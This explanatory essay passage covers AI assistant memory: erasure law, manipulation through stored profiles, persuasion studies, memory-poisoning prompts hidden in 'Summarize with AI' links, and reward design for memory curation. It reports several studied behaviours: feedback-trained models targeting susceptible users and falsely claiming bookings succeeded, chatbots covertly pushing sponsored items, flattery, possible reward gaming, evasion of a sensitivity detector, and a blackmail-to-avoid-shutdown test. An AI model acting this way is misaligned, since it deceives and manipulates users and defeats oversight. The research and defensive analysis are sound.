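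Although the GDPR doesn't mention memory summaries, a sentence about Ruth in a summary is personal data, just as the original chat is. The most plausible reading is that the company has to delete the entry and then rewrite or delete any summary that still reveals the pregnancy. That duty falls on the company, so Ruth probably shouldn't have to track down each copy herself.

It is less certain how far her request extends to clues. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that data can count as sensitive if it reveals a sensitive fact indirectly, as the name of someone's partner can reveal their sexual orientation. By that reasoning, the question about cheese could be health data, but it doesn't follow that a request to forget the pregnancy is also a request to erase the question.

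Companies also struggle to erase data from more ordinary databases. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) reports on a check that European privacy regulators coordinated during 2025. The regulators chose the subject partly because they often receive complaints about it, and they found obstacles to fully implementing the right.

California's CCPA gives consumers a narrower right, to have a business delete personal information it collected from them. This right may not cover inferences, because a business could argue that it produced "anxious about money" itself and didn't collect it from Ruth. That argument is much weaker for a summary that repeats what she said about her pregnancy. Since 2025 the CCPA has also stated that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it, so a business can't exclude a summary or a model merely because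 of its format. California's rules let a business delay deleting data from backups until it next restores or uses them.

### Remembering what not to mention

Sometimes a user wants the assistant to avoid a subject rather than erase it. If Ruth had miscarried, she might mainly want the assistant to stop bringing up the pregnancy. An assistant that erased the entry but still had her chats about prams might suggest baby clothes. To avoid the subject reliably, it needs some record that it should. But if Ruth is worried about who might read her file, she would probably want that record erased too.

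Models often fail to follow a request to forget when it is recorded in the obvious place, as an instruction in their context. When Xie and colleagues gave models the whole conversation, including the request to forget, GPT-5.6 Luna complied in 26.8% of test questions and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 53.6%. DeepSeek also withheld facts it hadn't been asked to forget. It failed to answer 81 questions about unrelated facts, and in 66 of those cases it replied that it didn't have the information.

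Keeping the record of a deletion request outside the model's context would be safer, and separate software could use it there to block matching entries before they reach the model. Ohrimenko's system normally keeps no such record. If an application needs one, Ohrimenko advises marking it so that the system never puts it into the model's context. The CCPA allows businesses to keep a confidential record of deletion requests for limited purposes, such as complying with the law.

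The record can reveal less about some facts than others. For a password, the software could store a scrambled fingerprint that lets it recognise the password without storing the password itself. People can describe a pregnancy in too many ways for this to work, so the software needs a rule for a broad category, like those in FENCE. Ruth should also be able to set an end date for the rule. She may want to ask about pregnancy again in two years, and she shouldn't have to explain to the assistant why it had been avoiding the subject.

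## Can memory be used to manipulate the user?

Suppose Ruth asks her assistant to explain a pension form, and her file contains the entry "anxious about money". The assistant could use the entry to explain the fees slowly, put the one figure she needs at the top and mention that she has until April to decide. It could also use the entry to pressure her into buying a pram, by telling her late one evening that a discount ends at midnight, and neither reply would have to contain anything false.

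Helpful influence gives a person reasons to weigh, or makes those reasons easier to understand. Manipulation exploits something that weakens their judgement, such as fear, tiredness or not knowing who benefits. One practical test is whether the influence would still work if the person knew what the assistant was doing and why. Ruth would probably be glad to learn that the assistant had simplified the form because money worries her. She would be less likely to buy the pram if she learned that it had mentioned the deadline for the same reason.

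By this definition, an assistant can manipulate someone without lying. Nobody has to plan it either, because a model can pick up the behaviour in training. Some pressure isn't manipulation. If Ruth asks the assistant to nag her about her savings, the nagging can work even though she knows what it is for.

### Does knowing the user make persuasion stronger?

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people debated questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person argued an assigned side for about ten minutes against another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that people ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than when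 two people debated without the facts. Human debaters got no measurable benefit from the same facts.

That result compares GPT-4 with people. Measuring what the personal facts added requires comparing GPT-4 with and without them. The paper originally reported that this difference was also statistically significant. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, withdrew that claim because of a calculation error. The odds were 49% higher with the facts, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 3% lower to 128% higher.

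Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, made the same comparison with far more people. In their three experiments, 76,977 adults in Britain talked to models that were trying to persuade them about one of 707 political issues. The researchers personalised the models in three ways:

- They put the person's initial opinion, and the reasons the person gave for it, into the model's instructions.
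- They trained models on conversations that came with this information and nine demographic and political facts.
- They trained a second model to use all this information to pick the most persuasive of several possible replies.

On average, personalisation moved people's opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no method of personalisation added more than 1 point. The average persuasive conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points, so personalisation accounted for about a twentieth of the effect. Telling the models to concentrate on facts and evidence worked better, adding 2.3 points compared with telling them to be persuasive. It also made them less accurate: 62% of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate with that instruction, against 78% with other instructions.

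The two studies conflict less than they appear to. In Salvi and colleagues' study, only about 150 people debated each version of GPT-4, so the corrected interval easily includes a benefit as small as the one Hackenburg and colleagues found. The difference in format may also matter. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, which may have made the choice of argument more important, while the models in the larger study could present many facts over conversations that averaged seven turns.

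Other evidence is thinner. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found that ChatGPT's messages had more influence when they matched the reader's psychological profile, in studies with 1,788 people in total. Only one study reviewed in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) explicitly used personalisation. *Ψ-Bench* (2026) reports much stronger persuasion when a model can see a client's full profile, but another model scored those conversations, and automated judges tend to rate personalised answers higher than people do. An assistant may not need a profile to influence people. In an experiment with 407 participants, described in *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan (2026) found that people were more likely to side with an AI assistant than with an expert, even when the assistant had no information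 about them.

None of these profiles resembles a year of memory entries. The closest test is Google DeepMind's *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), in which 992 people talked with a model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. For one group, the model received summaries of the earlier conversations. These people didn't feel closer to the model than people whose model remembered nothing, and they accepted no more of its impossible suggestions in a test at the end.

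Less reassuringly, people whose model had a memory accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions, and the number of personal details they shared rose faster from day to day. Both results could be due to chance, because the researchers measured many things and didn't adjust these two results for that. The model also wasn't trying to sell anything or change anyone's mind. If the second result holds up, memory helps an assistant collect more of the personal details it would need to persuade someone.

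### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and users noticed. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether an everyday assistant could push a political view less noticeably.

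Researchers built an assistant and recruited 3,160 people to use it. People who already used another AI could bring a profile from it. After four weeks, the assistant began arguing against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It was instructed to do so only in passing, when a conversation offered a natural opening. Eight weeks later, those users' opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction. In another group, a single conversation in which a chatbot argued openly against the person's view moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, these shifts would change the result by about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

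The hidden arguments probably failed because the assistant had too few chances to make them. After five weeks, basic income had come up in conversation with only a third of the users. The researchers then added an economics story and some suggested topics to the app, but 40% of the users still never encountered the subject. An assistant trying to change Ruth's politics would have to wait for her to bring up politics, or risk her noticing the attempt.

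The same obstacle hardly exists in shopping, because people choose to ask the assistant what to buy. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose one from a real catalogue. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. The table's last column gives the share of the books each person named as promoted that were actually sponsored, averaged across people. Anyone who noticed no promotion counts as zero.

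| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that listed sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people to pick them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people without their noticing | 40.7% | 9.5% |

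The persuasive chatbots praised the sponsored books, but their success was most strongly associated with casting doubt on the other books or describing them flatly. Tailoring the pitch to the shopper was the only form of praise associated with more sponsored choices. The experiment doesn't show what memory would add, since it covered a single session and the researchers picked the sponsored books at random. A seller with access to Ruth's file could choose which pram to promote to her and frame its doubts about the others around cost.

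The researchers also ran something close to the test of disclosure. Each person could keep the chosen book or take a dollar, and could choose again after learning which books were sponsored and what the chatbot had been doing. The share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points among people the chatbot had tried to persuade, and by about 1 point among those who had used the search engine. So some of the influence depended on people not knowing about it, although most of those who had kept their book kept it again.

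### A memory of what works on you

A memory system can also record what makes a person give in. *MERIT* (Kirti, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for selling car insurance. For each customer, the system stores past conversations, an estimate of how open the customer currently is to persuasion, which sales strategies worked, and the pattern of concessions in earlier negotiations. At each turn, it drafts three possible replies and a second model scores them. The system then saves the best reply, along with the reason it suits that customer.

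The customers were 60 invented people, each with at least one renewal conversation a year over a decade, and their circumstances changed after events such as an accident or a loss of income. MERIT scored 4.10 and 4.74 out of 5 for persuasive appeal with two models, beating the other memory systems in the test, though this doesn't show that it would work on real customers. Building such a system doesn't require retraining a model, because all of the selling experience is in stored notes.

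An ordinary assistant also needs to know what works for its user. The entry "Ruth follows explanations better with a worked example" is useful because it helps her understand things. "Ruth agrees when told that an offer is about to end" would be just as easy to learn from her conversations and would also predict her behaviour, but it helps someone get her to agree. An assistant has no good reason to keep that entry, and a rule against storing it would be simpler to enforce than a rule about how to use it.

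### Training on approval

An assistant can learn to exploit its users even if it has nothing to sell. Companies can train models on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings through reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of such training on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with ordinary safety training. They had other models play the users and supply the ratings.

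In one setting, users talked about problems such as drug use, and some gave a thumbs-up when the model encouraged the habit. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to encourage such habits. When the researchers then had only 2% of users reward this behaviour, the model learned to recognise those users and encourage them, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. The descriptions of the susceptible users initially implied that they were gullible, but the result held when the researchers removed that hint and left other differences between the groups.

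The obvious remedies worked poorly. Safety examples made little difference, even when they made up as much as three-quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings, but it made matters worse in one where users wanted to book tickets and the booking tool failed. The model had learned to say that the booking had succeeded, and with the filter it instead learned to talk users out of booking, which would be harder to catch. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the problem, and when only 2% of users were affected, the trained model scored much like the original.

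The model identified susceptible users from a description in its context. An assistant's memory entries also go into its context, so an entry such as "User relies on the assistant to make decisions" could serve as the same kind of cue. The experiment used simulated users and models that are now old, so it shows a possible mechanism but not how common it is.

A milder case occurred in a real product the following year. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. The company later named a new training signal based on users' ratings as one likely cause, and said memory had made the flattery worse in some cases. Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are harder to exploit individually, because the model usually knows nothing about them. A company that trains on users' ratings could get some of the same protection by leaving out of the training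 data any memory entries that were in the context when the user gave the rating, though the conversation would still reveal a good deal about the user.

### When the assistant can change what the user wants

Better ratings wouldn't fully solve this. Even if Ruth rates every reply honestly, an assistant that tries only to please her can do so by giving her what she wants or by changing what she wants into something easier to give. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this problem.

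In the usual theory, an AI system picks actions to maximise a total score, and the scoring rule stays fixed. Carroll and colleagues let the rule depend on θ, the person's state of mind, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's action a in situation s can change θ as well as the situation. There are then at least two ways to add up the score over time:

Σ R(θₜ; sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) or Σ R(θ₀; sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

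R is the person's rating of each step. In the first sum, she rates each step in her state of mind at that moment, while in the second she rates every step as she would have at the start.

This example has two steps and uses invented numbers. In the first step, the assistant can leave Ruth's feelings about money alone, which scores 0, or dwell on what might go wrong. If it makes her worry, in the second step it can send her daily budget warnings, which she now finds comforting.

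| Who does the rating | Step 1: the assistant worries her | Step 2: it sends budget warnings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth at each moment | −2 | +5 | +3 |
| Ruth as she was at the start | −2 | −2 | −4 |

An assistant that maximises the first total will worry her, and she will end up sincerely satisfied, while one that maximises the second will leave her alone. Learning more about her preferences would not settle which total is correct, because each row already describes them accurately.

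The problem gets worse the longer an assistant remembers a user. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates the first step at −100, but that step changes him, and he rates each later one at +100. His ratings add up to zero after two steps and to a positive total from the third onwards, so the system gains from influencing him only if it has at least three steps. An assistant that will remember a user for years has far more time to make up for the first bad rating than one that will forget her in an hour.

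Always using the starting preferences can also fail. If Ruth is already anxious when she starts using the assistant, it would keep feeding her anxiety and count any recovery as a loss. Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of success, and each either rewarded some influence that people would object to or was so cautious that in many situations the best action was to do nothing. They also show that the same numbers can fit a case where the influence is welcome. A teacher who gets a reluctant pupil to love the piano fits Bob's pattern fairly well.

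A company can't tell from satisfaction scores alone whether its assistant is serving people or reshaping them, so it also has to limit how the assistant can influence them. A pupil knows what the teacher is trying to do, but the assistant that worries Ruth would probably fail if she knew what it was trying to do.

Memory can cause a weaker version of this by accident. If the assistant has recorded that Ruth is "anxious about money", it may show her only budget hotels, and her booking then seems to confirm the entry. To prevent this, the system should record which options it showed her as well as which one she chose, because a choice from a list of cheap hotels is almost no evidence of how she feels about money. If the assistant sometimes shows her the full range of prices and she still picks the cheapest, that is better evidence, though she might just be saving for a house.

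### Entries planted by outsiders

People outside the company that runs an assistant can also try to steer it, by planting text meant for its memory in something it reads, such as a web page or a shared document. Microsoft (2026) calls one form of this "AI Recommendation Poisoning". Some companies put a "Summarize with AI" button on their websites whose link carries a hidden instruction for the reader's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft identified more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, and noted that tools for making them are freely available. These figures count attempts and don't show how often an assistant stored the instruction.

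When the method does work, the user is unlikely to notice. Ruth clicks a button to summarise an article about prams and gets her summary. Three months later she asks which car seat to buy, and the assistant recommends one from that retailer. She has long forgotten the article and takes the recommendation as advice from an assistant that knows her.

The main defence is to record where each entry came from. The system can then treat text from a website as that website's claim, and not as Ruth's preference or an instruction to the assistant unless she confirms it. If she later finds out that a site planted something, the system can delete everything that came from that site. In the tests by Zhan and colleagues described earlier, source labels stopped a model from taking actions that the user hadn't authorised.

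The button exploits a gap in this defence. Its link puts the instruction into the message sent to the assistant, so a simple system would label the text as coming from Ruth. The label has to record that the text came from a link and that she only clicked on it. The system also has to keep that label each time it rewrites its notes. Otherwise "a retailer's page included an instruction to remember the retailer as trusted" can become "User trusts this retailer" in the next summary.

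### Advertising and the developers' rules

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, people on the Free plan and the cheaper paid plan, Go, may see them. The other plans have no ads, and neither do accounts OpenAI identifies as belonging to people under 18. In May, OpenAI announced plans to extend the test to Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea.

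An assistant's memory can help determine which ads its user sees. Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads Go Live With User Ad Controls* quotes a setting that lets ChatGPT "use past conversations to make the ads you see more relevant", which was unavailable on an account with memory turned off. Users can also delete their ad data and manage personalisation at any time. If they decline personalisation, ChatGPT still picks ads using the current topic and limited details such as general location and device type, as Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* reports. Advertisers receive total views and clicks, but no chats or memories.

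Keeping Ruth's file from advertisers protects her privacy, but it doesn't rule out manipulation. ChatGPT could show her an ad for an expensive loan because its memory records that she is anxious about money, without the lender ever seeing that entry. Barring sensitive or inferred entries from influencing ads would help, as would telling her which entry led to an ad.

OpenAI's most important promise is that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers. In the bookshop experiment, placing sponsored books first in a chat raised their share a little above the 20% expected by chance. Telling the chatbot to argue for them more than doubled that share, and labels barely reduced it. Advertising within an answer is therefore a much greater threat than an ad beside it.

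Both OpenAI and Anthropic have written rules against manipulation. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, tells them not to steer users towards an agenda of their own, whether by psychological manipulation or by hiding relevant facts, and discourages them from fostering emotional reliance on them. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude allows influence through evidence and sound argument, but forbids techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses. It says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, and shouldn't manipulate users against their interests even when the business deploying it tells it to.

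A written rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. The bookshop experiment, early in 2026, tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. All five pushed the sponsored books when told to, with no significant difference between them. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that regulators could require companies to separate recommendations from commercial aims, and could have independent auditors examine the instructions models receive. The auditors would need to see the memory entries too, because the same instruction to sell a pram could lead a model to frighten Ruth about money and another parent about safety.

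## How can a model be trained to curate memory well?

In most memory systems, a developer writes instructions telling a general-purpose model which facts to save and what to do when two of them conflict. The model gets no feedback on whether its notes were useful. *Memory-R1* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how this can go wrong. A user called Andrew says he has adopted a dog named Buddy, and in a later conversation says he has adopted another named Scout. The model mistakes this for a contradiction, so it deletes the note about Buddy and adds one about Scout.

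A better instruction could fix that mistake. *MemRSI* (2026) lets the model correct an entry only when the old claim was wrong. If both claims were true at different times, the model has to keep the old entry and add another that records the change. But nobody can write an instruction for everything a user might say. Du describes hard-coded rules as predictable and easy to debug, but unable to account for context.

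Some researchers therefore use reinforcement learning to train models to curate memory, scoring the model's edits with a formula called the reward. The model learns a policy, which is a way of choosing an edit in each situation.

### Learning from later answers

Memory-R1 gives the model the same four choices as Mem0 for each new fact: add an entry, update one, delete one or do nothing. A second model then answers a question using the edited memory. The choice gets a reward of 1 if the answer exactly matches the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't, so nobody has to label which edit was right. Yan and colleagues needed only 152 training questions from LoCoMo, a collection of long dialogues. In their example, the trained model updates the first entry to say that Andrew has two dogs, Buddy and Scout.

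With Llama 3.1 8B, a judge model gave Memory-R1's answers 62.7 out of 100 and Mem0's 45.7. Better notes explain only part of this gain, because Yan and colleagues also trained the model that answers the questions. Reinforcement learning may not have been essential. A version trained to imitate GPT-5 instead scored 58.8, and with a Qwen model, imitation scored 61.1 and reinforcement learning 61.5.

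Wang, Takanobu and colleagues (2025), in *Mem-α*, score the memory itself as well as the answers:

r = r₁ + r₂ + βr₃ + γr₄

Here r₁ is the score for later answers, r₂ is the share of the model's commands that run without error, r₃ rises as the memory gets shorter relative to the original text, and r₄ is the share of edits that another model considers valid. The weights β and γ were 0.05 and 0.1. Training raised the average score of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, from 0.389 to 0.642, while GPT-4.1 mini without this training scored 0.517 with the same memory design. Without r₄, the trained model reached only 0.543. Raising β to 0.4 shrank the memory by more than half and lowered the score to 0.509.

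One of their examples resembles the problem with Ruth's supplement. After a conversation about noise in flats, GPT-4.1 mini's record of events covered only what the user had asked, while the trained model also recorded the assistant's response. However, Wang and colleagues left contradictions out of the training because they considered the existing tests of them unrealistic. Their model was therefore not specifically trained to make the kind of edit Ruth needs when her deadline moves to October.

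### How AgeMem trains a model

In those two systems, the model that manages the memory does nothing else. *Agentic Memory* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents AgeMem, in which one model both manages the memory and does the user's task. The model can add, update and delete stored entries, retrieve them into its context, summarise that context and filter out what it doesn't need.

Each training exercise has three stages:

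1. The model reads some background facts in a casual conversation and decides which to store, without knowing what anyone will ask.
2. The software clears the model's context but keeps its stored entries. It then sends distracting messages, which the model should filter out or ignore.
3. The model receives a question and has to retrieve what it needs to answer it.

Clearing the context matters because the model could otherwise answer from the conversation without having stored anything.

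The model attempts each exercise several times, and the software compares the attempts:

A = (R − average R) / standard deviation of R

R is the total reward for one attempt, and the average and standard deviation cover all attempts at the same exercise. Every step of an attempt receives the same A. If an attempt does better than average, training makes all its choices more likely, including the decision in the first stage to store a fact. This also rewards any bad choices in that attempt, but the undeserved rewards should mostly cancel out over many exercises.

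The total reward combines separate scores for the answer, the handling of the context and the handling of the memory, and subtracts points if the model takes too many turns or overfills its context. A judge model rates the answer from 0 to 1. The memory score is the average of three parts:

| Part | How AgeMem scores it | What it could miss in Ruth's file |
|---|---|---|
| Storage quality | The share of new entries that a judge model rates as high-quality, given the coming question and its answer | A password counts as high-quality if the question asks for it |
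| Maintenance | 1 if the model updated or deleted anything, otherwise 0 | Deleting her allergy earns as much as deleting an expired deadline |
| Relevance | A judge model's rating of how well the retrieved entries match the question | Her pregnancy may be relevant to a letter that she doesn't want it in |

Yu and colleagues trained AgeMem only on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from several Wikipedia articles. They tested it on HotpotQA and on four kinds of simulated task, including household chores and science experiments. With Qwen2.5-7B, AgeMem averaged 42.0%, compared with 37.1% for Mem0, the best other system, and 33.4% for AgeMem before training. With Qwen3-4B, it averaged 54.3%, compared with 45.7% for the best other system and 45.6% before training.

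Scoring the memory and context as well as the answer seems to have helped. On HotpotQA, answer scores rose from 0.509 to 0.544 when the researchers used the full reward instead of rewarding answers alone, and the rated quality of the stored entries rose more, from 0.479 to 0.533. But none of the five tests involves remembering a person, and Yu and colleagues name long-term conversations with real users as an important next step.

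The maintenance score is meant to reward "meaningful" updates and deletions, according to the main text, but the formula in the appendix rewards any update or deletion. If nothing in a file needs changing, a model can still earn the point by deleting something, even something important. The trained models didn't exploit this much. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 0.13 updates and 0.08 deletions per exercise, so it didn't earn the point in at least 79% of exercises. Qwen3-4B averaged 0.34 updates and 0.22 deletions. A stronger model, or one trained for longer, might learn to earn the point every time.

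### What the rewards leave out

All three systems mainly pay for answering later questions correctly, and this gives a model a reason to store almost anything. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a later question is about Ruth's pregnancy, and a correct answer earns 1. Storing the fact earns 0.02 × 1 = 0.02 on average, and omitting it earns 0. A policy that maximises its reward will store the pregnancy, and would still do so if the chance were one in a thousand. If the developer subtracts a penalty c for storing it, the expected reward becomes:

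0.02 − c

The policy then omits the fact only if c is greater than 0.02.

Mem-α's reward for short memories acts as a penalty on every entry, but it is far too small to matter here. A ten-token entry from a 20,000-token conversation lowers the reward by 0.05 × 10 / 20,000 = 0.000025, which is 1/800 of the penalty needed.

AgeMem's storage score could have more effect. If the model has stored four good entries and adds the pregnancy, which the judge rates as useless for the coming question, the share of good entries falls from 1 to 0.8, lowering the memory score by about 0.07. If the developer gave the memory and the answer equal weight, this drop would outweigh the 0.02 and the model would learn to leave the pregnancy out. But it would also leave out Ruth's peanut allergy if questions about it were equally rare. The score penalises irrelevant entries regardless of how much harm they could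 do or prevent. A correct answer about a lethal allergy also gets no more reward than one about a favourite colour.

A penalty for sensitive facts would therefore have to vary with the harm, and developers would have to tune it by experiment. AgeMem's training divides each difference in reward by the spread of rewards across attempts. When attempts at an exercise differ only in whether they stored the pregnancy, even a tiny penalty affects the model as strongly as a large one, so the real threshold could be well below 0.02.

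The training questions make over-storing even more likely. LoCoMo has about 150 questions for each dialogue, all about what the speakers said. A model trained on such questions learns to store enough to answer far more of them than Ruth would ever ask.

Training also gives models little practice at forgetting. In *AtomMem* (2026), removing the delete operation barely affected performance, because the tests mostly involved collecting facts that never conflicted. *Memory as a Controlled Process* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that learns during use from whether each task succeeds. It is initially set to treat both forgetting and doing nothing as slightly harmful. Its reward comes only from the current task, so removing an outdated entry gets no credit for helping with a later one.

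Even the option to do nothing has little to do with discretion. In *CMI-Mem* (2026), the reasons for skipping a fact are that it is redundant, common knowledge or not worth recording. *Fortunate Recall* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 mini with Memory-R1's published instructions and no training. The model did nothing in 89.3% of 65,411 decisions and still ended up with about 107 entries per invented user. The same label covers a fact the system already had, a trivial remark and a secret it ought not to keep, so the 89.3% doesn't show how often the model used discretion. A fifth operation, for declining to store something because it is sensitive, would let developers identify and score those decisions.

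### A fourth goal for memory

One of the five aims Du lists for a memory system is governance, which covers privacy, deletion requests and an organisation's policies. None of the three rewards includes governance. It is also missing from the goals OpenAI published with its June 2026 redesign of ChatGPT's memory. Those goals are to carry useful context forward, follow the user's preferences and stay current.

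OpenAI tests each goal with requests whose answers memory should improve. When a user asks what to buy for "my photography setup", ChatGPT should recall which camera they own. When a vegetarian asks for meal ideas, it should suggest vegetarian ones, and after a user's trip to Singapore ends, it should stop recommending restaurants there. In its account, OpenAI mentions restraint only as something a user might request, such as "don't bring up Stan again". Ruth would have to anticipate every subject she didn't want raised, and she would usually realize she needed an instruction only after the assistant had raised one.

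A test of restraint would check both what a model stores and how it uses it. After the chat about train seats, the file shouldn't include Ruth's pregnancy unless she agreed to it. After a year of questions about flights and budgets, it shouldn't include a guess about her state of mind. If she did agree to store the pregnancy, the letter about the boiler should still leave it out. PersistBench and PersonaMem-v3 already test parts of this, but they score how a model uses facts about a user, not its decision to store them.

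An assistant that remembered nothing would pass all these tests, so developers should report restraint alongside the other three goals. They should also avoid averaging all four, because better recall could then offset storing things the user never wanted kept.

### Where a better signal could come from

Developers could penalise a model whenever it stores a sensitive fact without permission. Another model would have to detect these facts, and the first model would learn to store them in forms the detector missed. If storing "User is pregnant" incurs a penalty of 0.05, storing "User avoids soft cheese and needs cover at work from November" may incur none and still help the model answer many of the same questions. The model that Williams and colleagues trained got around a filter in much the same way. If the detector mistook harmless facts for sensitive ones, the model would learn to discard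 those too.

Scoring the whole memory file against a target would avoid having to assign a value to each entry. *DeltaMem* (2026) bases 80% of the reward on a comparison between the memory after the model's edits and a generated target. If the targets left out pregnancies that users hadn't asked the assistant to remember, storing one would lower the score. But whoever writes the targets, or the instructions for generating them, has to guess what each user would want.

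Users' corrections and deletions are more direct evidence, but most users may never supply any. Suppose 5% of users look at their memory file, and those who do delete half of the entries they would object to. Users would then delete only 2.5% of the objectionable entries, and a system that treated every remaining entry as approved would be wrong about the other 97.5%. It would also learn to write entries that people don't notice, since users are less likely to delete a vague line in a long summary than a blunt one.

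A deletion is hard to interpret, too. Ruth might remove the September deadline because it has passed, the line about money because it is wrong, and the pregnancy because it is private. To tell these apart, the company would have to ask her why, and a record of her answer could reveal what she wanted erased.

A better approach would be to show a random sample of willing users a few of their entries and ask which ones they would have wanted saved. This would reach people who never open the settings page, although those who agree to take part may differ from those who don't. Rewarding the model whenever a user agrees to save a new entry would be riskier because, as the research on training for approval suggests, the model could learn to phrase its requests in whatever way gets users to agree.

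Paired cases would teach a model when to use what it remembers. In one case, Ruth asks which cheeses she can eat, and the assistant should use its entry about her pregnancy. In the other, she asks for a letter to her landlord, and it shouldn't. A model that always uses the entry gets only one of the two right, as does a model that never uses it, so neither would get any reward if the reward required both answers to be right. Pairs could also test what the model stores, with one conversation in which Ruth says she is pregnant and asks the assistant to remember it, and another in which she only mentions it.

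Somebody has to write these pairs and decide on the right answers, which is easy for the landlord example and harder for a question about maternity pay at a firm Ruth might apply to. Clear cases are the easiest to write and the least disputed, so a model could see thousands of them and get little practice with the difficult ones.

Written principles can cover situations that no example covers. A developer could adopt the principle "Don't keep a fact that the user would be surprised to find in the file" and have a judge model score each edit against it. Mem-α's fourth term already uses a judge to score edits, but only for validity. However, a judge has to guess what would surprise Ruth, and if it comes from the same family as the model being trained, the two may share wrong ideas about her. A model can also learn to recite a principle without following it.

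### Would the habits carry over?

Record-keeping skills seem to transfer fairly well. AgeMem was trained on questions about Wikipedia and improved at simulated chores. Mem-α, which Wang and colleagues trained on texts of up to 30,000 tokens, still worked on texts of more than 400,000. It is less clear whether a habit of restraint would transfer, and the closest evidence comes from research on other kinds of behaviour.

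In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as one in which an AI can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations, which reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also discussed its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with a larger set of such examples.

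A much smaller set of quite different examples did equally well. In these, the assistant gave careful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma. The model trained on them also did best overall on a broader audit of misaligned behaviour. Training on near-copies of the test can lower the test score without improving the model's behaviour much elsewhere, and Kutasov and colleagues warn that this also makes the remaining problems harder to detect.

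This suggests that thousands of examples like the chat about train seats could be a poor way to teach a model restraint in what it remembers. The model might learn to leave out pregnancies mentioned in travel questions but still record a miscarriage mentioned in a question about sick leave. It might learn more from advising people on the records they keep, for example by explaining to a manager why a note about an employee's pregnancy doesn't belong in a shared planning file.

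The principles a model learns first can also change what it learns from examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing the principles they were meant to follow, then on examples of good behaviour. Two models given the same examples could adopt different values, depending on which documents they had read. A model that sees an assistant decline to store a diagnosis might conclude that health is a forbidden subject, or that it should ask before keeping anything that could hurt the user. Only the second lesson would help with Ruth's allergy, and documents that explained the reasons behind the principles could make that lesson more likely.

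Anthropic's more recent findings are mixed. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. But Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents design training to fix ten known failures. The best fixes also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't trained against, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. One of the ten failures was violating privacy, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026).

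These findings are compatible, because correcting a specific failure that a benchmark can measure is a smaller task than giving a model a good character. Restraint in memory could be trained in the same way if developers had good benchmarks for it. The privacy benchmarks in that study mainly test whether a model shares information appropriately, so they wouldn't show whether it had saved information it shouldn't have. Blackmail is also easier to recognise as wrong than an unwanted memory entry. Two users can tell an assistant the same fact and want opposite things done with it, so a habit that transfers perfectly from one user to the other would still be wrong for one of them.

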